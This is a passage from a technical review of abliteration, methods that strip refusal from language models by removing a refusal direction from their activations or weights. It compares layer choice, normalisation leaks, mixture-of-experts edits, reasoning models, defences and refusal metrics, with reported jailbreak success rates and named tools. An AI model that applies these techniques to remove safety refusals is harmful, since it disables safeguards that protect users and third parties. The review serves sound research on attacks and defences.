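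Removing directions from several layers together raised compliance in this model to about 37%. This result is consistent with a refusal direction that changes from layer to layer, or with the replication's explanation that refusal is spread over several directions. Most of the refusal remains unexplained. Directions from every layer in a sweep could also perform badly if the model has decoy directions, as in *Decoy Direction Optimization*.

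### Choosing a direction from the activations

Some tools avoid testing every layer. According to Young, failspy's program chooses the layer with the longest difference-in-means vector. Length is an unreliable criterion because the residual stream is a running sum, and its vectors tend to grow with depth. A late layer can have a longer difference than an earlier one just because all its activations are larger.

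COSMIC, the method from Siu and colleagues that compares activations instead of outputs, tests what each candidate does to the model. The candidates come from every layer and the last five template tokens. COSMIC first finds the 10% of layers where harmful and harmless activations have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that refusal is most visible there. For each candidate r, it then runs harmful prompts with r ablated and harmless prompts with r added, and averages the resulting activations in those layers at the first output token. The score is

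cos(harmless with r added, harmful) + cos(harmful with r ablated, harmless)

where each term compares two averages. A perfect score of 2 would mean that adding r gave harmless activations the same direction as unmodified harmful ones, and that ablating r did the reverse. Like the 2024 rule, COSMIC also excludes late layers and candidates that change the model's predictions too much on harmless prompts.

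The score measures whether one set comes to resemble the other, regardless of how the two differ, so a candidate that carried a lot of topic information could also score well. Siu and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and note that COSMIC's directions sometimes performed worse than those from earlier methods.

COSMIC doesn't depend on the model's replies, so it can work when a model refuses everything. Siu and colleagues made the model do this with a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. In one condition, they used the system prompt only while choosing among the candidate directions. In the other, they also used it while computing the candidates, so the model was refusing both sets of prompts. They then ablated the selected direction, removed the system prompt and measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

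| Model | System prompt only during selection | System prompt during extraction too |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 83% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 46% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, the contrast sets still differed in harmfulness but no longer in whether the model refused. The resulting directions worked well in the Llama models and much less well in the Qwen models. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction, it induced nearly as much refusal as the refusal direction in Llama-3 but much less in Qwen2. Representations of harm may therefore be more closely tied to refusal in recent Llama models, though this is only a plausible connection because the two studies used different model versions and interventions. For the Qwen models, the result suggests that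 finding a good direction requires prompts that differ in the model's response, even when the direction is measured at the template tokens.

### One module's output or the summed stream

The researchers behind all these sweeps measured the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier modules have added. An experimenter can also measure the output of one module before it joins the stream. At a template token, the two measurements have an exact relationship. Averages of sums are sums of averages, and the embedding is the same for every prompt, so

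r(stream) = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where dᵢ is the difference-in-means of the i-th module's output. If earlier modules contributed (6, 0), mostly from differences in topic, and the current module contributes (1, 3), the stream gives (7, 3). Its cosine with the current module's difference is only 0.66.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) tested whether this choice matters for steering. They used Mistral-7B, a transformer, and Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They attacked both models with a jailbreak that dictates an agreeable opening for the reply, and the attack succeeded about 98% of the time. They then added a refusal direction to make the models refuse again. For each model, they used the same steering strength in all three conditions.

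| Direction estimated from | Added to | Attack success, Falcon-Mamba | Attack success, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module output | Module output | 6% | 15% |
| Module output | Summed stream | 6% | 23% |
| Summed stream | Summed stream | 100% | 48% |

With 100 prompts per condition, the difference between 15% and 23% could be due to chance. The results depended much more on where the researchers estimated the direction than on where they added it. Directions from MLP outputs worked as well as those from attention outputs, so the advantage does not come from attention's ability to move information between tokens.

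The stream's direction failed partly because it produced unreadable text. When Bosco and Srinivasan tested a defence that also takes its direction from the stream, only 9.5% of Falcon-Mamba's replies to the attacks were coherent, and the judge counted incoherent text as compliance. At lower strengths, the direction could restore coherent refusals, but only within a narrow range. In Mistral, the stream's direction still halved the attack's success rate.

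Bosco and Srinivasan's comparison at matched strength tested adding a direction, whereas abliteration removes one, so it does not show whether the summed stream or module outputs give the better estimate for removal. Removing a direction completely involves no strength setting that could push activations far outside their usual range, though it can still damage a model. Removal can work with either estimate. Arditi and colleagues sharply reduced refusal in all 13 models by removing directions taken from the summed stream. When Bosco and Srinivasan removed Falcon-Mamba's own direction, estimated from module outputs, unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 10.5% to 41.5%.

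Their results on detecting harm suggest the same distinction between prediction and control as the early work on Vicuna. A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream perfectly separated harmful from harmless prompts. In Falcon-Mamba, an internal quantity that controls how much each token writes to the running state also predicted harm very well, but holding it constant did not change refusal.

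### When the model reasons before answering

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer. They therefore have two places where the model has read everything it needs but has not begun the next part of its output. The first is the template tokens after the request, and the second is the marker that ends the reasoning. When the model reaches that marker, it may already have written arguments for refusing.

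Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. They computed difference-in-means directions at two token positions and pushed activations away from refusal at one layer, across all tokens. They tested this on 100 harmful prompts, all of which the model refused without intervention.

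| Chain of thought | Direction from | Steering during the answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, kept fixed | End of request | Yes | 39% |
| Original, kept fixed | End of reasoning | Yes | 43% |
| None | End of request | Yes | 70% |
| Written anew under steering | End of request | Yes | 94% |
| Taken from the steered run | None | No | 48% |

The original reasoning made refusal harder to reverse, since compliance was 70% without it and about 40% with it. Reasoning produced under steering did the opposite, leading to 48% compliance even after the steering stopped. If the steering (39%) and the new reasoning (48%) had worked independently, together they would have produced about 68% compliance. The observed rate was 94%, which suggests that they reinforce each other.

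The condition with 94% compliance is probably the relevant one for abliteration, because an edited model writes its own chain of thought with the edited weights, so its reasoning changes along with its answer. The 39% and 43% rates come from a model that had to continue from reasoning it wrote before the intervention. Refusal can persist through that earlier text, so these rates are not evidence that reasoning models resist weight edits. Yang and colleagues also subtracted a fixed vector at one layer, whereas abliteration removes a component everywhere.

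The experiment covers one model, and its rates are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer in each condition. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning often appealed to ethics while the steered reasoning did not, but they did not test whether deleting those passages would change the answer. They also tested automatic methods for recognising this model's refusals on 50 replies that they labelled by hand. Searching for stock phrases found 36% of the refusals, while a classifier found 84%. For reasoning models, a layer sweep scored by phrase matching could therefore favour layers that change how the models word refusals more than how often they refuse.

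### Training that spreads or moves refusal

The best layer and position also depend on how developers taught the model to refuse. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, uniform refusals make the refusal direction easy to find. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts with longer refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Each longer refusal contained a neutral overview of the topic, followed by an explicit refusal and the reason for it. They then abliterated the original and fine-tuned models, computing new directions for each.

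| Model | Original: refusal before and after the edit | Retrained: refusal before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% |

Refusal fell by less than 10 percentage points in the retrained models, compared with nearly 80 in the originals. The edit also damaged the retrained models more. The retrained Llama-2's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and 11% of its replies became incoherent. The original lost less than one point on MMLU and stayed fully coherent.

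Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the resistance to longer refusals spreading the signal over more dimensions. As evidence, they report that abliteration reduced the distance between average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the retrained version. Another possible explanation is the token position. At the template tokens, just before the reply, the retrained model is about to write an overview, and the refusal comes several sentences later. A direction measured there may contain little of what causes the refusal. The smaller change in distance is consistent with both explanations, and measuring directions after the overview would help to distinguish them.

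Part of the high refusal rate may come from the scoring, because a language-model judge labelled replies as safe or unsafe. A reply that gave only the harmless overview and never declined could therefore count as a refusal. The main comparison also doesn't include models fine-tuned on the same number of short refusals, which would show how much of the effect comes from the extra safety training itself.

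*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) traces the refusal direction in the one-billion-parameter chat model OLMo-2 to the training signal from the first tokens of refusals. This signal produces updates to the model's activations that line up with the difference-in-means direction. If most refusals begin with the same word, training pushes activations in much the same way each time.

The paper uses stable rank to measure how concentrated the changes are. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all directions in a matrix, divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. Strengths of 5, 1 and 1 give 27/25, or about 1.1, so nearly all the change lies along one direction. Three equal strengths give 3. More varied first tokens raised the stable rank, and models with a higher stable rank tended to lose less refusal when the experimenters ablated one direction. This supports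 the idea that ablating a single direction works because refusals open in similar ways, but according to the paper, varied refusals alone are unlikely to be a complete defence.

Training can also teach a model to refuse without the refusal direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites work by Xie and colleagues, who randomly ablated this direction during fine-tuning so the model learned to rebuild refusal after the ablation. This reduced attack success by about 95%. A complete edit keeps the component along the ablated direction at zero, so a model trained this way has to rely on other directions.

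*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also describes a 2026 study by Lan and colleagues, who fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to resist adversarial prompts. Refusal still occupied few dimensions afterwards, but its representation had moved to an earlier layer. Reusing the layer chosen for the original model could therefore work badly and give the false impression that refusal had spread across more dimensions.

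*RefusalGuard* (2026) uses two measurements that can distinguish these cases. The first tracks the fine-tuned model's activations along the original model's refusal directions. The second extracts new directions from the fine-tuned model and compares them with the old ones. If the signal along the old directions weakens but the new extraction finds a strong signal elsewhere, fine-tuning has moved the representation of refusal. A weak signal in both measurements would be better evidence that the representation has faded, provided that the new extraction covers enough layers and token positions.

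## Tests of which matrices to edit, and designs where the match fails

Arditi and colleagues edit everything that writes to the residual stream, including the embeddings and any output biases, but most later work edits only the attention and MLP output matrices. Heretic does this, and so do studies that build on it. *WRDO*, for example, differs from Heretic only in how it computes the direction. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young runs every method inside Heretic and notes that Heretic's version of difference-in-means, unlike the original, leaves the embedding unchanged.

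Heretic also sets the edit strength separately for each layer and can leave layers far from the most strongly edited one unchanged. A model edited this way generally doesn't meet the conditions of the equivalence proof, even if its architecture does.

### What leaving out the embedding forfeits

If an edit leaves out the embedding matrix, the residual stream can still have a component along r̂, because each token keeps its embedding's component at every layer. That component depends only on the token, not on anything the model has computed about the request.

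The remaining component also tends to matter less with depth, because modules usually read a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream's length tends to grow as more modules add to it. If the length grows from 1 to 50, an embedding component of 0.1 goes from 10% of the length to 0.2%.

Some models also use the embedding table to score the next token. Leaving the embedding unedited has an advantage in these models, because editing the table would change those scores too.

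No published experiment appears to compare how often the same model refuses when the edit includes the embedding and when it omits it. Arditi and colleagues describe only the full edit, and Young uses only the version without the embedding. Comparing their results can't show what difference the embedding makes, because they also used different models, prompts and edit strengths.

Editing close to the input does not always break a model, since Arditi and colleagues edited the embedding to remove a direction found at a later layer and their models stayed coherent. In a blog post that was not peer-reviewed, the practitioner msuiche reports removing a direction at the first layer of Qwen3.8-27B, after which the model returned empty replies to all 96 prompts. The cause was probably the direction rather than the location of the edit. Apparently for the same layer, msuiche reports that the direction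 separated new prompts less well than one computed from shuffled labels.

### Attention outputs or MLP outputs

msuiche also edited the attention and MLP matrices of Qwen3.8-27B separately. Editing all the attention output matrices raised the share of prompts that the model answered by 6 percentage points, and editing all the MLP output matrices raised it by 72. Editing both kinds, 126 matrices in 63 of the 64 layers, produced answers to 81.2% of the prompts. The unedited model answered 3.1% of a set of 32.

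If all these figures come from the same 32 prompts, the two partial edits gained 2 and 23 answers and the combined edit gained 25, the sum of the separate gains. This suggests that the MLPs write most of the component that refusal depends on in this model.

Attention may still matter a lot for refusal despite this result. Attention has to bring information about the request to the last token before an MLP there can use it, and an attention-only edit leaves that information intact along every direction except r̂. How much attention and the MLPs each contribute to refusal may also vary between models. In earlier work on Llama-2 7B, Arditi and his collaborators induced refusal by changing only six attention heads.

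It is also easy to multiply an attention output matrix by r̂ on the wrong side without noticing. The edit must remove r̂ from the matrix's output, but if the matrix is square, r̂ has the right length to multiply either side, so the mistake causes no error message. Young checked a public program for a related method and found that it edited square attention matrices in the wrong space. Four of the models in the study have such matrices, and Young dropped the method.

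### Weight edits and runtime ablation compared

Few experimenters have compared the two interventions directly, probably because the proof seems to make this unnecessary. Arditi and colleagues tested runtime ablation on JailbreakBench and the weight edit on HarmBench, and relied on the proof to connect the results. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* uses the two interchangeably and calls both directional ablation, so we can't tell from its results whether they differ.

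msuiche did compare them, on Qwen3.8-27B, and the model answered 81.2% of the prompts under either intervention. A later table gives similar results for two sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Unedited | Runtime ablation | Weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General refusal | 3.1% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Computer security, private set | 12.5% | 96.9% | 100% |

With 32 prompts in each set, the interventions differ by one prompt in each row, in opposite directions.

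msuiche presents the agreement as a consequence of the one-matrix identity, but the two interventions were not exactly equivalent. The weight edit left the embedding and the first layer alone, whereas runtime ablation removed what they had written along the direction from the second layer onwards. Runtime ablation also acted only at the end of each layer, and not after the attention module's write. msuiche also describes using a separate direction for each layer, and the directions of neighbouring layers had a similarity of about 0.88. Any of these differences could have produced different results.

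The near-equal rates are therefore weak, indirect evidence that these differences, including the omitted embedding, matter little for refusal in this model. Answering 26 of 32 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 65% to 91%, and equal totals can occur despite different answers to individual prompts. The general prompts were also the ones msuiche used to compute the direction.

In a later correction, msuiche describes changing every number and version in 1,210 replies that the scoring had counted as answers, and all 1,210 still counted. The comparison therefore measures whether the model appears to answer, and would miss a difference in accuracy.

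### Normalising a module's output

In the transformers that Arditi and colleagues studied, a module's output goes straight into the residual stream. A post-norm model first divides the output by its root mean square (a measure of its overall size) and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. If o is the output of the matrix and γ the list of gains, the stream receives

y = γ ⊙ o / rms(o)

where ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. The division only changes the length of the vector, so it cannot create a component along r̂. The gain can, because it stretches some coordinates more than others.

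In the earlier worked example, r̂ was (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the edit changed what a module wrote from (3, 1, −2) to (1.44, −1.08, −2). The following table adds a gain of (1, 2, 1).

| Step | Original matrix | Edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the matrix | (3, 1, −2) | (1.44, −1.08, −2) |
| Its component along r̂ | 2.6 | 0 |
| After multiplying by the gain | (3, 2, −2) | (1.44, −2.16, −2) |
| Its component along r̂ | 3.4 | −0.864 |
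| Component after dividing by the root mean square | 1.57 | −0.56 |

The edit works as intended on the matrix's output, but the gain then restores a component about a third as large as the original one, with the opposite sign. In general, the component that reaches the stream is

(γ ⊙ r̂)ᵀo / rms(o)

so the edit would have to clear γ ⊙ r̂ from the output, which here is (0.6, 1.6, 0), but it clears r̂. The two point the same way only if the gain is equal on every coordinate that r̂ uses.

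The leak comes from the rest of the module's output, which the gain tilts towards r̂, so it is not simply a weaker version of the original refusal signal. It can support refusal only if that part of the output differs between harmful and harmless prompts. The algebra therefore shows that a leak exists, but not how many refusals it restores.

Directional ablation avoids this problem because it subtracts the component from the residual stream after the module has added its normalised output. In a post-norm model, removing a direction can therefore work well in a runtime test but less well as a weight edit.

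Even a weight edit that removed the right direction would not match runtime ablation exactly, because removing a component shrinks the output and the normalisation then divides by a smaller root mean square. In the example, the root mean square falls from 2.16 to 1.55, which enlarges the rest of the output by 39%. The effect is usually much smaller in a vector with thousands of coordinates. If the removed component accounts for 1% of the output's squared length, the rest grows by about 0.5%.

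Young lists Gemma 2, Gemma 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's open models OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 as post-norm models. According to *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the first Gemma and OLMo models normalised only each module's input. Gemma 2 added a second normalisation to the output, while OLMo 2 moved the normalisation from the input to the output. The 2024 experiment used first-generation Gemma models, so it could not have revealed this problem.

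*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) encountered the same normalisation when splitting attention's output into contributions from separate heads, which should add up to the whole, a ratio of 1. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct the ratio was 3.05 when the calculation ignored the output normalisation and 0.9999 when it included it. In Llama-3.1, which has no output normalisation, the ratio was 1.0008. These ratios confirm that OLMo's normalisation changes a matrix's output before it reaches the stream. They don't measure the leak, because a gain that scaled every coordinate equally would also move the ratio away from 1 but would restore nothing along r̂.

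### Allowing for the gain

Young tested whether the leak affects refusal by adjusting the edit to account for the gain. The edit was a variant of abliteration that removes the harmless average from the direction and roughly preserves the length of each matrix row. Young applied it with and without the adjustment to four post-norm models and measured refusal on 972 harmful prompts with an automatic judge.

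| Model | Refusal after the ordinary edit | Further fall with the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 45.2% | 4.2 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40.4% | 19.9 points |
| OLMo-2-32B | 3.6% | 3.1 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 65.0% | 7.5 points |

Refusal fell in all four models, as expected from the algebra if the leak helps sustain refusal. If the adjustment had no effect and refusal were equally likely to rise or fall in each model, it would fall in all four about 6% of the time.

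The size of each fall in refusal is uncertain because Heretic searches for the settings of each edit partly at random, and Young ran one search per edit. When Young repeated the searches for two smaller models with a new random seed, refusal changed by a median of 9.4 points, which is more than three of the four falls in the table. The separate searches may also have chosen a stronger edit for the adjusted version, which would lower refusal for a reason unrelated to the gain.

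The adjustment also seriously damaged two models. Compared with the original models, Gemma-4-31B lost an average of 21.4 points across five capability benchmarks, and OLMo-2-32B lost 8.1. In the study's main runs, which ignored the gain, no model lost more than 4.2 points. Gemma-4-31B's largest drop was 53.0 points, on the coding benchmark HumanEval.

The model whose refusal fell most also lost the most capability, so part of the fall may reflect general damage. This is less of a concern for Gemma-2-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, but their refusal fell less. Young notes that many gains are close to zero. This may contribute to the damage, because compensating for a very small gain can require a large change to the weights.

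The experiment is best read as a partial test of the algebra, because Young verified that the adjusted matrices had the intended mathematical property but did not measure the component along r̂ in the residual stream while the edited models ran. The leak can't explain all the refusal that remains after an edit, because Olmo-3.1-32B still refused more than half the prompts after the adjustment.

The match also holds in some other recent designs. Most layers of Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B replace ordinary attention with a form that keeps a running summary of earlier tokens, but they still write to the stream through an output matrix, which Heretic edits in place of the usual one. Four of Young's models also accept images, but Young gave them only text. These models receive an image as vectors that take the place of token embeddings, so a full edit would need to cover the matrix that produces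 those vectors.

### Layers with many experts

The proof still holds for a mixture-of-experts model, but such a model has many more write matrices. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the second model in msuiche's report, has 43 layers, each with 256 experts and one attention module. This makes about 11,000 write matrices, compared with the 126 that msuiche edited in Qwen3.8-27B.

An experimenter has to edit every expert, including those the model rarely uses. Suppose one expert remains unedited, its output has a component of 2.0 along r̂, and the router gives it a weight of 0.3. Whenever the router selects that expert, it adds 0.6 along r̂ to the residual stream.

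At runtime, a single subtraction from the experts' combined output does the same work as editing all 256 expert matrices in the layer.

Editing only the attention matrices is much less work, since there is one per layer, but it failed in msuiche's test. On a set of 33 prompts of increasing severity, DeepSeek answered 81.8% before the edit and 63.6% after it. Removing the same direction at runtime raised the rate to 100%. On general refusal prompts, the model answered 15.6% with the attention edit and 59.4% with the runtime intervention.

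msuiche at first took such results as a sign that weight edits are unsuited to this architecture. But the weight edit covered only the attention outputs, and a later correction indicates that the runtime intervention acted on the experts' combined output. The comparison is therefore mainly between attention outputs and expert outputs, and it points the same way as the 6 and 72 points in Qwen.

### More than one residual stream

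DeepSeek V4 Flash also keeps several parallel streams for each token and mixes them between layers. The equivalence then depends on whether the edit reaches every write and whether the mixing treats all coordinates alike, which is the condition that Shi and colleagues identified. msuiche argues that the equivalence fails because the vector after mixing is a sum with no single matrix behind it, but that can't be the reason, because an ordinary residual stream is also a sum and the proof handles it one write at a time.

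For example, suppose a layer reads the average of two streams. If both have a component of 0 along r̂, so does their average. If the edit missed some writes and one stream has a component of 2.0 while the other has 0, the average has a component of 1.0. A partial edit can fail this way in any transformer, but parallel streams give the component more routes to later layers.

msuiche's best-known measurement on this model seemed to show the importance of ablating the sum. Removing the direction from the attention output left 34.0% of refusals, while removing it from what msuiche believed was the mixed stream left 3.8%. The explanation was that other modules write the component back when the intervention cleans only one module's output.

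Corrections from September 2026 undermine this explanation. msuiche found that the software had delayed the mixing step, so the second intervention had acted on the expert output before it joined the streams. When msuiche tested the real mixed stream, intervening there worked better than on the attention output but worse than on the expert output. The 34.0% figure also came from a scoring program that didn't save the replies, so nobody can check it.

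Removing the direction from one module's output worked better than removing it from the total, but the comparison may not have set the component to zero. The vector that msuiche released for DeepSeek uses a strength well above 1, which reverses the component instead. If the comparison used similar strengths, the two interventions were different operations, and the proof can't be used to predict which one reduces refusal more. msuiche did not edit all 11,000 matrices, so the report doesn't compare a complete weight edit with runtime ablation on this model.

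## Comparisons of edited models

An edited model that stops refusing a request may still give no harmful content, or give harmful content that is wrong or useless. Many comparisons of edited models count only refusals, so they don't measure how often the models gave harmful content or how accurate and useful it was.

### Refusal, harmful content and competent help

Arditi and colleagues print three replies from weight-edited models that are scored differently by a search for refusal phrases and by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. Asked for proof that the Earth is flat, Llama-3 70B offered to help and then listed evidence that the Earth is round. Gemma 7B answered a request for weapon instructions with a confident recipe that contained nothing dangerous. Qwen 72B began with a stock refusal and then gave a general outline of what the user had asked for. The phrase search counts the Qwen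 reply as a refusal and the other two as compliance, while Llama Guard 2 labelled the Qwen reply unsafe and the other two safe.

Neither measure tests whether an answer would work. Measuring competence requires tasks with checkable results, and *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites two studies that used them. David and Gervais found that removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Carleo and colleagues found that abliterated coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into code, but that model size limited how often they succeeded. One would expect both results from an edit that adds no knowledge.

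*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that a classifier found harmful content in 75.1% of the non-refusing replies from its larger edited models, so about a quarter of the apparent compliance was harmless by that measure. Across all its edited models, 65.8% of the non-refusing replies reached the 512-token limit, so the judges evaluated only the beginning of these answers.

### How keyword counts mislead

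Phrase matching misses refusals that use unusual wording and counts answers with warnings as refusals. In 2025, Young compared a list of marker words with a classifier trained to tell refusals from disclaimers, using 900 replies from six abliterated models. The list flagged 250 replies as refusals, the classifier flagged 39, and both flagged 28 of the same replies. The list included words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which often appear in warnings attached to answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal rate was 50% according to the list and zero according to the classifier.

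Without those general words, the list flagged 29 replies as refusals. The classifier flagged 39, but the two had only 11 replies in common. Two measures can therefore give similar totals while counting mostly different replies.

Cohen's kappa is a better test than comparing totals, because it measures agreement on individual replies and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

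*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares two ways of labeling refusals, keyword matching and the WildGuard classifier. It measures their agreement with the statistic κ, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. On replies from unedited models, the two methods agreed about 92% of the time (κ = 0.73). On replies from the larger edited models, they agreed 72% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 53% agreement, so κ was 0.40.

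The fall probably reflects a change in how the models reply. Unedited models mostly refuse outright, with a stock phrase near the start, whereas edited models often answer and add a warning later. Across 42 edited models, keyword matching counted 8.4 percentage points more refusals than WildGuard over full replies. Over the first 100 tokens, the overall rates differed by only 0.5 points, but the rates for individual models differed by an average of 7.0 points, in either direction. Heretic searches for the best edit by counting keywords in those first 100 tokens, so the count it optimises can be above or below WildGuard's, depending on the model.

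Nobody has checked which measure is closer to human judgement on these edited models. For ordinary models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites the benchmark SORRY-Bench, where agreement with human labels was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges. WildGuard agreed well with a second language-model judge on the edited models (κ = 0.82), but both could be wrong about the same responses.

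### The 2024 results on HarmBench

Arditi and colleagues' results cover models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a test's set-up can affect the outcome. The researchers tested weight-edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, both with and without each model's default system prompt. They used the benchmark's classifier to measure the attack success rate, the share of requests for which the model produced the harmful behaviour.

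| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

For Qwen 7B, the edit did about as well as an automated search that finds a separate jailbreak suffix for every request, which succeeded 79.5% of the time. For Llama-2 7B with its system prompt, the suffix search did better than the edit, succeeding 34.5% of the time. Results without a system prompt are more relevant to open-weight models, because anyone who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt.

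The wording of the default system prompts does not explain the gap between the Llama-2 and Qwen families. Llama-2's prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only tells it to be a helpful assistant. However, giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen 7B lowered its success rate only from 79.2% to 75.5%. The researchers then tried 12 system prompts on both 7B models. Llama-2's success rate averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Llama-2 seems to follow system prompts more closely.

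In the edited Llama-2 models, the system prompt must work through other directions, because the component along the refusal direction stays at zero.

### What the 2024 edit did to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues ran six standard tests on all 13 models before and after the edit. Apart from TruthfulQA, scores fell by less than one point on average, and most changes were too small to distinguish from noise. The largest loss was on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, where Qwen 7B fell from 48.1% to 41.8%. The model also lost 2.0 points on MMLU. Yi 34B had smaller but statistically significant losses on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

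TruthfulQA tests whether a model gives true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. All 13 models scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower after the edit. If each score had been as likely to rise as to fall, all 13 would have fallen only about once in 8,000 times. The researchers note that the test covers conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. When a question assumed that the government was hiding alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B disputed the assumption. The edited version said there was no definitive proof but suggested reasons for a cover-up.

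This suggests that the direction also influences how readily a model contradicts the user. The edit doesn't remove that tendency entirely, since the edited Llama-3 70B still corrected the claim that the Earth is flat.

The researchers ran these tests without chat templates, as a public leaderboard did at the time. The scores therefore show that the edited models kept most of their knowledge and reasoning on plain text, but don't directly measure how well the models reply in conversation.

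### Ablation, subtraction and fine-tuning

Arditi and colleagues also compared ablation with two other ways of removing refusal from Llama-3 8B. One was activation addition in reverse, which subtracts the vector r at the layer where they measured it. The other was fine-tuning on 243 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, which they generated with Mistral 7B, a model that seldom refused.

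The comparison measured side effects with cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. Lower is better. The loss was computed on web text, on the answers in the Alpaca dataset, and on the unedited model's own replies to harmless instructions.

| Intervention | Refusal score | Safety score | Loss on web text | Loss on Alpaca | Loss on own replies |
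|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 1.912 | 0.195 |
| Ablation | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 1.944 | 0.213 |
| Subtracting r | 1% | 16% | 2.469 | 1.912 | 0.441 |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 1.626 | 0.273 |

All three interventions almost eliminated refusal phrases. Subtraction had given the team trouble early on, but in the paper it worked about as well as ablation across the 13 models, though it disrupted harmless text more. The unedited model's loss of 0.195 on its own replies corresponds to a typical probability of 82% for each token. Ablation lowered this to 81%, fine-tuning to 76% and subtraction to 64%.

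The earlier two-dimensional example shows why subtraction disturbs harmless prompts. The average component along r̂ was 6.4 for harmful prompts and 1.4 for harmless ones, and r had a length of 5. Subtracting r moves the harmful average to 1.4, as intended, but also moves the harmless average to −3.6. Ablation moves both averages to 0, which is much closer to the original harmless average.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less clear. The loss on the model's own replies rises whenever its style changes, even if the new replies are just as good, and the fine-tuned model learned from another model's answers. The fine-tuned model's lower loss on Alpaca may have a similar cause, since the researchers suspect that Mistral's answers resemble those in Alpaca. With 100 prompts, the difference between safety scores of 15% and 8% could be due to chance. Fine-tuning took only about 10 minutes, but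 the researchers say the harder part is assembling good examples of compliance, which ablation does not need.

### Four programs compared in 2025

Within 18 months, several public programs automated the edit in different ways. Young tested four of them on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. Heretic worked on all 16, but failspy's program worked on only five because it depends on software that supports few architectures. Only three models had scores for the original and for versions edited by three of the programs. The table gives their GSM8K scores, with the change from the original in brackets.

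| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58% | 40.11% (−4.47) | 43.59% (−0.99) | 44.35% (−0.23) |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52% | 48.37% (−0.15) | 47.61% (−0.91) | 48.29% (−0.23) |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89% | 52.08% (−18.81) | 72.40% (+1.51) | 70.51% (−0.38) |

Yi-1.5-9B had both the largest gain, 1.51 points, and the largest loss, 18.81 points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be noise but the loss could not. Scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, changed by at most 1.6 points.

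Several differences in design could explain the range. Heretic runs many trials with different layers and strengths, searching for a low refusal count and a low KL divergence. It does not test arithmetic during the search, so it can choose an edit that harms arithmetic. DECCP applies one edit without a search, and it can remove the harmless component from the direction and preserve the lengths of matrix rows. It also worked on compressed 4-bit weights. ErisForge wraps the model's layers in modules that change their outputs while the model runs. Young used each program's recommended defaults, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the method from those of the settings or the amount of computation.

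More seriously, the study gives refusal rates only for Heretic's edits. DECCP and ErisForge may have preserved arithmetic ability because their methods are better, or because they removed less refusal. A fair comparison would measure capability at the same refusal rate.

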